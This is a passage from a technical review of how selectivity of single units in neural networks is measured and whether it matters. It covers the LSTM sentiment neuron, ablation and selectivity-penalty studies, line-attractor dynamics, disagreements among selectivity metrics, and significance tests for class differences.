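| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 points, and on SST accuracy rose by 0.11 points. Donnelly and Roegiest infer that the neuron adds no crucial information and can even interfere. All four rows fit the first inference, but the rise on SST amounts to about one review in 900, which is too little to show that the neuron does any harm.

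Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 units chosen at random. Most of them beat the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy of 88.52 per cent fell in the lower tail of their scores. Only about 24 of the 1,000 random sets would have included the neuron, so its presence can't explain the result. The comparison shows that other units carry plenty of information about sentiment. It doesn't show that the neuron is ordinary, because a classifier with 100 adjustable weights has an advantage over a classifier with one. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a few other units that came close to the neuron's accuracy on their own.

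On IMDB, the neuron alone comes within a point of the full set, much as Radford and colleagues found. But the other 4,095 units together do too, so the network must hold much of the same information at least twice.

This design can't show whether the intact LSTM relies on the neuron. After each deletion, Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier, which could put more weight on other units. The LSTM's own readout weights were learned with the neuron present and stay fixed when it is removed. The deletion also affected only the recorded values. The LSTM had already processed the whole review with the neuron in place, and at every step the neuron could influence the other units through the recurrent weights, so some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from the neuron. A test of reliance would hold the neuron at a fixed value inside the LSTM, leave the readout weights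 unchanged and measure the change in the LSTM's own predictions.

Classifiers can also mislead in the opposite direction. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, point out that linear classifiers trained on a network's activations rank highly selective units as the most important. They tested this ranking by removing units from the network and reject it as a guide to what the network relies on.

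Donnelly and Roegiest also varied how they summarized the cell state over time, comparing its final value with its mean over all steps. They then added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review. For the long IMDB reviews, they tried adding one word and adding ten.

| Reviews | Rule for time | Unchanged | Positive ending | Negative ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Final | 91.76 | 52.17 | 72.16 |
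| SST | Mean | 88.03 | 89.13 | 89.02 |
| MR | Final | 87.52 | 57.22 | 59.52 |
| MR | Mean | 82.97 | 82.88 | 83.63 |
| CR | Final | 91.38 | 77.06 | 48.01 |
| CR | Mean | 89.52 | 90.05 | 90.98 |
| IMDB, one word | Final | 92.28 | 91.16 | 90.69 |
| IMDB, one word | Mean | 92.82 | 92.87 | 92.91 |
| IMDB, ten words | Final | 92.28 | 50.30 | 53.17 |
| IMDB, ten words | Mean | 92.82 | 89.73 | 92.68 |

A single word at the end of a short review is enough to ruin the final-state classifier, but it barely affects the classifier that uses the mean over all steps. On unaltered short reviews, the mean is usually less accurate. The choice between the two also affects how concentrated sentiment appears to be. The classifier gave large weights to more units with the mean than with the final state, so a researcher who used the mean would be less likely to see one unit stand out, even though the network is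 the same.

### Selectivity and importance in image networks

Much of the early support for the distributed view came from feedforward image networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether more selective units are also more important. They used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer convolutional network trained on the much larger photograph collection ImageNet. In the two convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, the responses of one filter across the image. The researchers computed each unit's class selectivity index, then set its activation to zero and measured how much the network's error rose.

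In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, or almost no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. In a summary for a general audience, DeepMind (2018), where the researchers worked, said that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

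The negative correlation between selectivity and importance came mostly from the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, and in later layers the two were unrelated. The selectivity index is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts that information, and got similar results. They also found that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's activations, made units less selective and networks more robust to removals. They suggested from this that selective units might even be harmful, but the evidence was only a correlation.

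One objection is that an overall error rate can hide damage to a single class. Zhou and colleagues found that removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, while gains on other classes kept overall accuracy about the same. Bowers and colleagues saw equally specific damage when they removed letter units from their recurrent network. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single removals but found that selectivity looked beneficial when they removed many units together.

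### Training networks to be less selective

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2021, first released in 2020) chose not to rely on ablation. Removing a unit shows what happens to a network that has learned to work with that unit, but it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Redundancy can also make vital information look unimportant when only one unit is removed.

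Instead, they changed what the network was trained to minimise:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \; - \; \alpha\, \mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual classification error, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives class $c$. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. For example, with $\alpha = -1$ and an average index of 0.35, the second term adds 0.35 to the loss, so training lowers the index unless that would raise the classification error by more. The average excluded the output layer because its units have to be selective.

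An 18-layer image network trained on Tiny ImageNet reached 51.57 per cent accuracy without the extra term, with an average selectivity index of 0.35. At $\alpha = -1$ the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. At $\alpha = -3$ the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Beyond that, accuracy fell as the penalty grew stronger. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 could lose 95 per cent of its selectivity with a drop in accuracy of about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ the 18-layer network reached about 25 per cent. Penalising $d'$, a close relative of $d$, gave results similar to those for the index, so the results are less likely to depend on one formula.

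A network could avoid the penalty by moving class information from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not merely shifted selectivity from single units to combinations. But the maximum was always higher than the selectivity of single units, and the penalty hardly changed it in the last two convolutional layers. The networks therefore still separated the classes along combinations of units near the output.

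These results are strong evidence that an image network *can* classify well with little selectivity in its units. They are weaker evidence about ordinary networks. Leavitt and Morcos accept that the penalty may lead a network to a different solution. If it does, a normally trained network could still depend on its selective units.

It's puzzling that networks learn selective units if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity in a 50-layer image network as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data. Over the next few passes, it fell again in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high near the output.

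Ranadive and colleagues then applied a very strong penalty on selectivity, $\alpha = -20$, to the early and intermediate layers. Networks that had the penalty from the start learned badly. Networks that trained normally for even one pass before the penalty began did almost as well as networks with no penalty. They conclude that selective units help at the very beginning of training and are mostly leftovers afterwards. They speculate that early in training, the network behaves almost like a linear one, so all its layers learn crude shortcuts to the classes at the same time. But early selectivity seemed to matter only under heavy penalties. At $\alpha = -1$, starting the penalty at once or after five passes made little difference.

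In a fully trained network, removing the most selective units from the early and intermediate layers did less damage than removing random ones. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones.

### What carries over to recurrent networks

These findings differ between early and late layers, which limits how far they apply to recurrent networks. A recurrent classifier with one hidden layer has no equivalent of the early layers. Its hidden state serves as memory and also feeds directly into the output layer. Its closest counterpart in an image network is therefore the last group of layers, where Ranadive and colleagues found that selective units matter. The evidence for those layers is mixed even in image networks, because Morcos and colleagues found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers.

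Removing a unit also has a different effect in the two kinds of network. A unit in an image network acts once per image, but a hidden unit in a recurrent network acts at every step, so setting it to zero throughout a 50-step sequence removes its contribution 50 times, along with anything it was storing. LSTM gates may also make a network more likely to store a piece of information in its own unit, as Radford and colleagues suggested, and the image networks in these studies have no such gates.

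Experiments on language networks support this caution. Lakretz and colleagues reduced an LSTM almost to guessing by removing one of its 1,300 units. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features harmed language-processing networks more than removing less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos limit their conclusions to image classification, and Ranadive and colleagues say that theirs may not hold for language tasks. The general lesson that a selectivity score does not measure importance still applies to language networks, but the correlations and accuracy figures do not.

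### A line of near-stable states

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* offers an account of how a recurrent network could spread the work of classification over many units. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and update gate networks (another gated design) to classify reviews as positive or negative. They then studied the movement of the whole hidden state rather than the activity of single units.

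Across 1,000 Yelp reviews, two or three dimensions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in a trained LSTM's hidden state, which has hundreds of dimensions. In untrained networks, the same number of dimensions accounted for far less. The state started each review near the middle of this small space. Words such as "amazing" moved it towards one end, words such as "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

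For this to work, the state has to stay where the last informative word left it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore looked for fixed points, states that the network leaves almost unchanged when it receives no input. If $F$ is the network's update, a fixed point $h^*$ satisfies $h^* \approx F(h^*, 0)$. They took states that the network had visited and adjusted them until the update hardly changed them, which gave about 500 fixed points. These points lay along a nearly straight line in the same direction as the readout weights, so moving along it directly changed the network's output. A line of stable states like this, which the network returns to from nearby states, is called a line attractor.

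The next step was to measure how long the line preserves a push. Near a fixed point, a linear formula approximates the update:

$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t$$

Here $\Delta h_t$ is the distance from the fixed point, and the matrices $J^{\text{rec}}$ and $J^{\text{inp}}$ give the sensitivity of the new state to the old state and to the input. The first matrix has modes, directions along which each step multiplies a displacement by a number $\lambda$. The displacement fades with a time constant of $\tau = 1/|\ln |\lambda||$ words. In the Yelp network, $\tau$ was about 1,000 words for the slowest mode and about 100 for the next two. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a displacement shrinks to 84 per cent of its size along the slowest mode and to 17 per cent along a mode with $\tau = 100$. Along a mode with $\lambda = 0.5$, it nearly vanishes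 within ten words.

The slowest mode pointed along the line, and positive and negative words pushed the state along it in opposite directions. In effect, the network counts positive words and subtracts negative ones. A classifier that ignores word order does almost as well as the LSTM on Yelp (93.37 per cent compared with 95.05) and better on IMDB (88.53 compared with 86.93), so counting is a plausible explanation for most of the networks' success.

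The tables in the formula come from the network's own equations, so they describe how a word changes the state, not just how activity correlates with class. But the approximation was off by about 10 per cent at each step, and the errors built up over a document, so a linearised version classified far less accurately. The simple recurrent networks sometimes found a different solution. Counting also can't handle "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines this problem using a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "not" reversed the meaning of the next four words and "extremely" strengthened the next one. The GRU still had a line attractor, but the two modifiers also caused short-lived changes of state. A unit involved only in those changes could be essential and still have the same final activation for both classes.

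The line also suggests a different reading of the experiment with "Wonderful". A network that kept a perfect count of positive and negative words could also fail, if the ten added positive words outnumbered the negative words in a review. The test therefore can't show whether the final state failed because recent words count for too much, as Donnelly and Roegiest inferred, or because the network counted all the words correctly.

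### What single-unit averages look like on the line

Let $z$ be the position of the final state along the line, and let $m_i$ be the amount by which unit $i$ changes when $z$ changes by one. The unit's final activation is then roughly a constant, plus $m_i z$, plus variation that has nothing to do with the line. If that other variation has standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and is unrelated to class, the standardised difference for the unit is

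$$d_i = \frac{m_i\,(\bar z_A - \bar z_B)}{\sqrt{m_i^2 \sigma_z^2 + \sigma_i^2}}$$

where $\bar z_A$ and $\bar z_B$ are the average positions for the two classes and $\sigma_z$ is the spread of positions within a class. Every unit with a non-zero $m_i$ has a mean difference. Its size depends on the unit's share in the line, and its sign on whether the unit rises or falls along it.

Suppose position along the line separates the classes with 95 per cent accuracy, as in the Yelp LSTM. With normal distributions, that corresponds to a $d$ of 3.3. The table compares the earlier small-gap unit, which has a mean difference of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10, with units that have larger shares in the line but the same amount of other variation.

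| Share in the line | Mean difference | Standard deviation within a class | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unit with the small gap) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| −5 | −0.20 | 0.12 | −1.7 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 3.1 |

A ranking by $d$ would make the last unit look like a sentiment detector and the first look close to noise, although both do the same job to different degrees. But if the readout weights are proportional to the shares, a unit's contribution to the output is proportional to the square of its share, so the last unit contributes 400 times as much as the first. A distributed code can therefore include units whose removal would barely change the output.

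Averaging over time steps has a milder effect here than it had on the unit that responded to one word. If evidence arrives evenly through a review, the classes drift apart steadily, and averaging over all steps gives half the mean difference found at the final step. Averaging also reduces the spread within each class, so $d$ falls by only about 13 per cent if each word also changes the state independently of the others.

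With more than two classes, the same mechanism can produce units that seem selective for one class. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained GRUs, LSTMs and update gate networks to classify news articles and other texts. With three unordered classes, the near-stable states formed a rough triangle with one class at each corner, and with $N$ classes they filled $N-1$ dimensions. A unit's class means are the positions of the corners along that unit's axis. If the triangle is equilateral and positions are measured from its centre, a unit whose axis points straight at the "sports" corner has means in the ratio 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so it looks selective for sports. A unit whose axis is turned 60 degrees from that has means in the ratio 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so it seems to respond to two classes alike. The two units differ only in the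 direction of their axes, and neither has a special role in the triangle.

None of this rules out a sentiment neuron. The fixed points could lie along a line on which almost only one unit's value changes, and that unit would then store the count by itself. The line's direction shows whether one unit or many store the count, and it can be found by comparing each unit's value at different fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plot the line in the few main dimensions of the hidden state instead of unit by unit. They describe the activity of individual units in their LSTM as inscrutable at a glance, which is consistent with a line shared among many units but doesn't establish it.

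## The case that the chosen measure decides which units look selective

Some of the disagreement over selective units may come from the measures rather than the networks. Bowers and colleagues called a unit selective for a letter if every word containing that letter activated the unit more than any word without it. Morcos and colleagues called a unit selective for a class if its mean activation for that class was high relative to its mean for the others. A unit can meet either definition without meeting the other, so two researchers could agree on all of its activations and still disagree about whether it is selective.

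### Four measures on one network

Gale, Blything, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, applied four measures to AlexNet, a feedforward network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and recorded from its last convolutional layer (conv5), two later hidden layers (fc6 and fc7) and the output layers.

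Localist selectivity is all or nothing, because any overlap between classes rules a unit out. Top-class selectivity is a graded version. The researcher ranks all the images by activation, counts how many images of one class come before the first image of any other class, and divides by the size of that class. If 30 images from a class of 1,000 lead the ranking, the score is 3 per cent. A localist unit scores 100 per cent.

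Precision also uses the top of the ranking, but a unit can score well even if some of the top images come from other classes. It is the share of the 100 most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Gale and colleagues adapted it from an earlier method that counted a unit as an "object detector" if people judged that more than 75 per cent of its top 60 images showed the same thing. The fourth measure was the class selectivity index.

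| Layer | Localist units | Mean top-class selectivity | Mean precision | Mean class selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | None | Below 0.25% | 9.6% | 0.49 |
| fc6 | None | Below 0.25% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| fc7 | None | Below 0.25% | 15.4% | 0.85 |

The average unit in fc6 scores close to the maximum of 1 on the index but very low on top-class selectivity, because fewer than one in 400 images of its best class activate it more strongly than every image from the other classes.

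A high precision score can be misleading. Of the 100 photographs that most activated the fc6 unit with the highest precision, 95 showed Monarch butterflies, so the earlier method would have classified it as a Monarch detector. But its most common activation for a Monarch was zero, and its activations for the other Monarchs were spread over its whole range. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* adds two measures from signal detection theory, the hit rate (the share of a class that activates a unit above some threshold) and the false-alarm rate (the share of all other inputs that do). The units that looked most selective had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both.

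False alarms are especially a problem for rare classes. AlexNet correctly classified about 1,240 photographs of Monarch butterflies. If 5 per cent of the other correctly classified photographs exceeded a unit's threshold, they would produce about 36,000 false alarms. Recurrent networks have the same problem when their classes are single words or speech sounds, but not when they read equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

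The measures can even disagree about which class a unit prefers. One unit in fc7 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but its precision was highest for orangutans, at 14 per cent. Such near-ties were normal. When Gale and colleagues computed the index for each unit's second-best class, the layer averages were 0.46, 0.82 and 0.83, almost the same as for the best class. The index compares one class with the average of all the others, so several classes can score high if most of the rest hardly activate the unit. A unit that responded equally to 100 of the 1,000 classes and to nothing else would score 0.82 for each of the 100. With only two classes, a unit can't score high for both, because each is compared only with the other.

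Gale and colleagues also used an image generator to make pictures that strongly activated each unit and asked 333 people whether the pictures had an object in common. For about 3 per cent of the fc6 units tested, at least 80 per cent of the answers were yes. The object people named matched the class with the highest index for only 19 per cent of these units.

### Three constructed units

To distinguish the measures further, Gale and colleagues constructed activations for three artificial units, using ten classes of 100 images each. The AUC values in the last column follow from their descriptions of the units.

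| Activations | Index | Precision | Top-class selectivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High for one image of a class, zero for everything else | 1 | 11% | 1% | 0.505 |
| High for all 100 images of a class, zero for everything else | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| High for everything, but 0.1 higher for one class | 0.06 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The unit that responds to a single image gets a perfect index because its mean for every other class is exactly zero, which makes the index $\mu/\mu = 1$, however small $\mu$ is. The unit's precision is 11 per cent, about what chance would give, because the other 99 images in the top 100 are tied at zero and about a tenth of them belong to the same class.

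The unit that is 0.1 higher for one class has the opposite problem. It separates that class from the other nine without error but scores low, because the index divides the gap between the two means by their sum. Means of 0.88 and 0.78, for example, would give an index of 0.06. This unit too would fall below the threshold of 0.5 that Bowers and colleagues used for letter units.

A unit can therefore be perfectly selective even if its class averages differ only slightly, provided the spread within each class is small enough. If the earlier unit with a gap of 0.04 had a standard deviation of 0.005 instead of 0.10, its $d$ would be 8. With 200 sequences in each class, the lowest value for class A would then almost certainly exceed the highest value for class B, which would make the unit localist.

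### When activations go below zero

The index has a further problem in recurrent networks, where class means can be negative. Leavitt and Morcos didn't face this problem because they computed the index in image networks after the step that sets negative activations to zero. The table shows how the small-gap unit's index changes as both means decrease while the gap stays at 0.04 and the standard deviation at 0.10.

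| Mean, class A | Mean, class B | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | −0.01 | 2 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | Undefined (division by zero) |
| 0.01 | −0.03 | −2 |
| −0.48 | −0.52 | −0.04 |

In every row $d$ is 0.4 and the AUC is 0.61, so the unit distinguishes the classes equally well. Leavitt and Morcos add 0.0000001 to the denominator so that the index is defined for units that never respond. This would change the index in the fourth row from undefined to 400,000.

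A unit's baseline also makes no difference to an output layer that adds up weighted activations. The layer computes $wh + b$ from an activation $h$, a weight $w$ and a constant $b$, so adding 0.5 to $h$ and subtracting $0.5w$ from $b$ leaves the result unchanged. A score that depends on the baseline is therefore affected by something the output layer can cancel with a constant.

The sign of a tanh unit is also arbitrary. Flipping the signs of its bias and all the weights into and out of it flips the sign of its activation but does not change the network's output. The next table shows which measures stay the same when such changes apply to a unit's value for every sequence.

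| Measure | Add a constant | Multiply by a positive number | Apply tanh | Reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Same | Changes | Changes | Same size, opposite sign |
| $d$ | Same | Same | Changes | Same size, opposite sign |
| AUC | Same | Same | Same | Becomes 1 − AUC |
| Class selectivity index | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Localist selectivity (no overlap) | Same | Same | Same | Same |
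| Top-class selectivity, precision | Same | Same | Same | Can change completely |

The last row matters for units such as the number units of Lakretz and colleagues, which store their information as negative values. Suppose a unit has an activation of −0.9 for one class and varies around zero for nine others. Its top-class selectivity is near zero because no class has an unusually high activation, even though the lowest class is perfectly separate from the rest. Martin therefore scores each unit twice, once for unusually high activations (ON selectivity) and once for unusually low ones (OFF selectivity).

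Of the graded measures in the table, AUC stays the same under the most changes. But once two classes no longer overlap, it stays at 1 however wide the gap between them, whereas $d$ keeps rising as the gap widens. Martin compared several common measures across many networks and found that none covered the full range of selectivity, because their scores clustered at the top or bottom of the scale.

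### Counting face-selective units

Gale and colleagues compared how high the scores were, while *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared how many units each measure picks out and whether those units matter to the network. Lado and Dobs chose a version of VGG-16, a feedforward image network, trained to recognise both faces and objects. Earlier ablations had shown that some of its kernels, the filters it applies across an image, are needed specifically for faces.

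They tested four ways of deciding that a unit prefers faces:

- a face selectivity index above 0.3, which they describe as a response at least twice as strong to faces as to other images;
- a $d'$ above 0.65;
- a rank-sum test, which compares the order of the activations, with $p < 0.001$ for faces against all other classes;
- a series of t-tests, in which faces had to beat every other category separately, with a correction for the number of tests.

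The face selectivity index picked out up to 20 per cent of the units in a layer, compared with at most 3 per cent for each of the other three measures.

The formulas and the cut-offs both contribute to such a gap. A unit with means of 0.02 for faces and 0.01 for other images has an index of 0.33, which passes the index test. If its standard deviation is 0.05, its $d'$ is only 0.2, which fails the $d'$ test. A unit with means of 0.60 and 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 fails the index test with 0.09 but passes the $d'$ test with 1. Units that are nearly always silent can easily reach a high index by chance, which may explain some of the 20 per cent.

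The order of the measures changed when Lado and Dobs combined each kernel's activations across the image into one number. $d'$ then picked out the most kernels, up to 35 per cent. Averaging over positions gave fewer selective kernels than taking the maximum or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). In a recurrent network, the number of "selective" units should similarly depend on the rule for combining time steps.

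Lado and Dobs then ranked the kernels in the last convolutional layer by the effect of removing them. The face selectivity index came closest to this ranking, but its rank correlation was only −0.29. The correlation is probably negative because the most important kernel had rank 1. The other three measures agreed with one another but not with the index or the ablations. This result favours the index, which is the simplest of the four measures and ignores the spread within each class, but a correlation of that size leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

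In a final test, Lado and Dobs used each measure to choose 96 kernels, then trained a classifier to distinguish 100 people using those kernels' activations. Accuracy was about the same for every measure. They read this as a sign that the kernels chosen with each measure carry comparable information. It could also mean that identity information is so widespread in that layer that the choice of kernels hardly matters, much as random sets of units did well in Donnelly and Roegiest's sentiment experiments. Testing 96 randomly chosen kernels would help decide between the two readings. The task also differs from the one that defined selectivity, because a kernel can respond more to faces than to chairs without distinguishing one face from another.

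From the middle layers onwards, the measures' rankings of units were more alike in a trained network than in one with random weights, and in the trained network the agreement grew with depth. The choice of measure may therefore matter less for units close to the output, but Lado and Dobs didn't test any recurrent networks.

### A fixed gap in a speech network

*EARSHOT* (Magnuson, You and colleagues, 2020) is a recurrent network model of human speech recognition with one layer of 512 LSTM units. Its input is a set of 1,000 words spoken by ten computer voices, presented in 10-millisecond slices. It is trained to map each word to an arbitrary pattern that stands in for the word's meaning, so it is never given labels for phonemes, the individual speech sounds.

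To find out whether the hidden units had become sensitive to phonemes anyway, Magnuson and colleagues adapted a measure from recordings of the human brain. They played the network two-phoneme syllables and averaged each unit's absolute activation (its size, ignoring the sign) over the first 100 milliseconds. If $m_i(p)$ is the average for unit $i$ over all syllables that begin with phoneme $p$, the phoneme selectivity index is

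$$\text{PSI}_i(p) = \text{number of other phonemes } q \text{ with } m_i(p) - m_i(q) > 0.3$$

With 39 English phonemes, the maximum score is 38, which a unit reaches for /b/ if its average activation for /b/ is at least 0.3 above its average for every other phoneme. Magnuson and colleagues found selective responses in 239 of the 512 units. The pattern of scores correlated with the pattern from electrodes over a speech area of the human brain, at 0.61 for phonemes and 0.90 for features such as voicing.

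The threshold of 0.3 determines which differences between averages count. The brain study had used a significance test, but in the network, very small differences easily reached significance. Magnuson, You and colleagues (2020) explain in *Supplementary Materials* that they therefore switched to a fixed gap. The settings they give there differ from those in the main article, with a gap of 0.15 and a window of 60 milliseconds. They say this gap made selective responses about as rare as in the human data. The number of selective units therefore depends partly on the threshold. The resemblance in pattern is more informative, though it is based on the same scores.

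A fixed gap threshold also doesn't account for the spread within each class. A unit with class averages of 0.55 and 0.20 has a gap of 0.35, which exceeds the 0.3 threshold, but if its standard deviation is 0.30, its $d$ is about 1.2. A unit with a gap of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a $d$ of 10, yet it doesn't count as selective under either setting.

Taking absolute values avoids negative means but hides some differences. If a unit's activation is 0.6 for /b/ and −0.6 for /p/, both become 0.6, even though the output layer can easily use the difference. The time window also hides differences. About 35 per cent of EARSHOT's units responded after a delay, and a further 29 per cent had complex responses over time. Magnuson and colleagues accept that the units' behaviour is more complicated than the index suggests, and they expect the network to rely on combinations of units instead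 of simple phoneme detectors.

*A tale of two lexica*, a later study, kept the index's name and the gap of 0.3 but applied the gap to a different comparison. It used three LSTMs, again with 512 units each, trained on 883 spoken words. The index counted, for each unit, how often a phoneme produced a response at least 0.3 above the *nearest* activation for any other phoneme. Suppose a unit averages 0.70 for /b/ and 0.30 for every other phoneme, but one recording of /p/ reaches 0.65. In EARSHOT the unit would get the maximum score of 38 for /b/. Under the later rule, only recordings of /b/ that reached 0.95 would count, so the unit might score close to zero.

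### What averages and strict criteria can each do

Comparisons of averages still have practical advantages. Leavitt and Morcos chose the class selectivity index because it resembles other widely used measures, is easy to compute and is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the network's weights. Training can therefore raise or lower it directly, which isn't possible with measures that count or rank inputs, because they change in jumps. Some of the index's faults are also easy to fix. Dividing the gap by the within-class spread, which gives $d$, solves the problems of baseline and scale and still requires only averages and standard deviations.

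Strict criteria have the opposite fault and can miss units that work as detectors, as Gale and colleagues admit about their own measures. In the layer just before AlexNet's final probabilities, almost every goldfinch image activated one unit more than most other images did, but the unit's top-class selectivity was only 8.4 per cent because a few other images also activated it strongly. In the final layer, where a unit's value is the network's probability for its class, the goldfinch unit scored 95.2 per cent and still failed the localist test, even though it is the network's own output for "goldfinch".

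The same would happen with the sentiment neuron of Radford and colleagues, which isn't localist either. If its values were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, its top-class selectivity would depend mainly on the number of reviews tested. It would be about 60 per cent with 100 reviews in each class, 35 per cent with 1,000 and 17 per cent with 10,000. A larger sample contains more extreme reviews, and a single extreme negative review can exclude hundreds of positive ones from the count. The AUC would stay at about 0.98, because the unit would separate the classes just as well.

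This dependence on sample size affects the comparison between recurrent and image networks. Gale and colleagues found no localist units in AlexNet, whereas Bowers and colleagues reported many in recurrent networks. Gale and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the recurrent networks had to hold several items in memory at once, and add that those networks were much smaller. But the tests also differed in sample size. A letter unit's activations had to separate words with the letter from words without it across at most 1,000 words, while a unit in AlexNet had to separate one class from the rest across more than 700,000 photographs.

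But differences between measures can't explain the whole dispute. Gale and colleagues suggest that Morcos and colleagues found selective units unimportant because the class selectivity index had picked the wrong units. Yet Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which doesn't have the index's faults. Martin also removed units and compared the damage to each class with the unit's selectivity for that class. The two were only weakly related, and the class that suffered most was rarely the one for which the unit was most selective.

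## Whether one unit's difference between classes is more than chance

The gap between a unit's class means has to appear in other sequences from the same classes before it is worth asking which measure describes the unit best or whether the network uses it. Significance tests check this. The example is the earlier unit, with class means of 0.52 and 0.48, a standard deviation of 0.10 and 200 sequences in each class.

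### Where the chance comes from

A trained network always responds to the same sequence in the same way, so running the 400 sequences again would reproduce the gap of 0.04 exactly. Chance matters when a researcher generalizes to all positive and negative reviews, because the 400 are only a sample.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this reasoning to the test scores of language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population and splits the score on question $i$ into two parts:

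$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's average score on the question and $\epsilon_i$ is the variation between attempts, which arises because the model picks its words at random. Reading the model's probabilities directly removes $\epsilon_i$, and so does reading a hidden unit's activation. All the variation in the unit's activation then comes from the choice of sequences, so only new sequences can make the class means more precise. The exception is a network that still has injected noise or dropout (the random silencing of units during training) switched on.

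The new sequences should also be independent of those used to build the network, because a network may separate its training sequences by class partly by having memorised them. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which tests units in a convolutional network for DNA sequences, keeps the trained network fixed and computes every p-value on a separate sample.

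A claim about an architecture, such as "LSTMs trained on reviews develop a sentiment unit", is also subject to chance in training. *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (2017) points out that LSTMs trained with different random seeds end up as different networks, because the starting weights, the order of the training data and dropout are all random. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "artifact", one trained network, from the "procedure" that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, a non-recurrent language model, to measure how much results vary between copies. Their Multi-Bootstrap draws random sets of seeds and test examples, both with replacement, recomputes the result and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects chance in both the training and the choice of test examples.

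Hidden unit 17 in one network has no counterpart in another, so a researcher has to compare something that every network has, such as its largest $d$. If the largest $d$ in ten LSTMs averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 1.6 to 2.4. Testing each network on more sequences would narrow this interval very little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten networks. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) trained each of its LSTM configurations with 28 seeds.

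### Two tests for two classes

Welch's t-test compares the gap between two class means with the amount by which such gaps vary from sample to sample:

$$t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/N_A + s_B^2/N_B}}$$

For the example unit, the denominator is $\sqrt{0.01/200 + 0.01/200} = 0.01$, so $t = 4.0$. The p-value is about eight in 100,000, which is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two population means were equal.

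Welch's test assumes that the sequences are independent and that the sample means are roughly normally distributed, which large samples usually ensure even if the activations themselves are not normal. The older Student's t-test also assumes equal spread in both classes, and it can produce many false positives when the smaller class has the larger spread. Suppose class A has 40 sequences with a standard deviation of 0.20 and class B has 400 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Student's test gives a standard error of 0.013, but the correct value is 0.032, so a unit with equal population means would show a significant difference about 43 per cent of the time. Welch's test uses the correct standard error and also lowers the degrees of freedom, the number that sets how large $t$ must be, from 438 to about 39. Derrick, Toher and White (2016), in *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust*, attribute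 the test's reliability to this adjustment, which depends on the sizes and variances of the samples.

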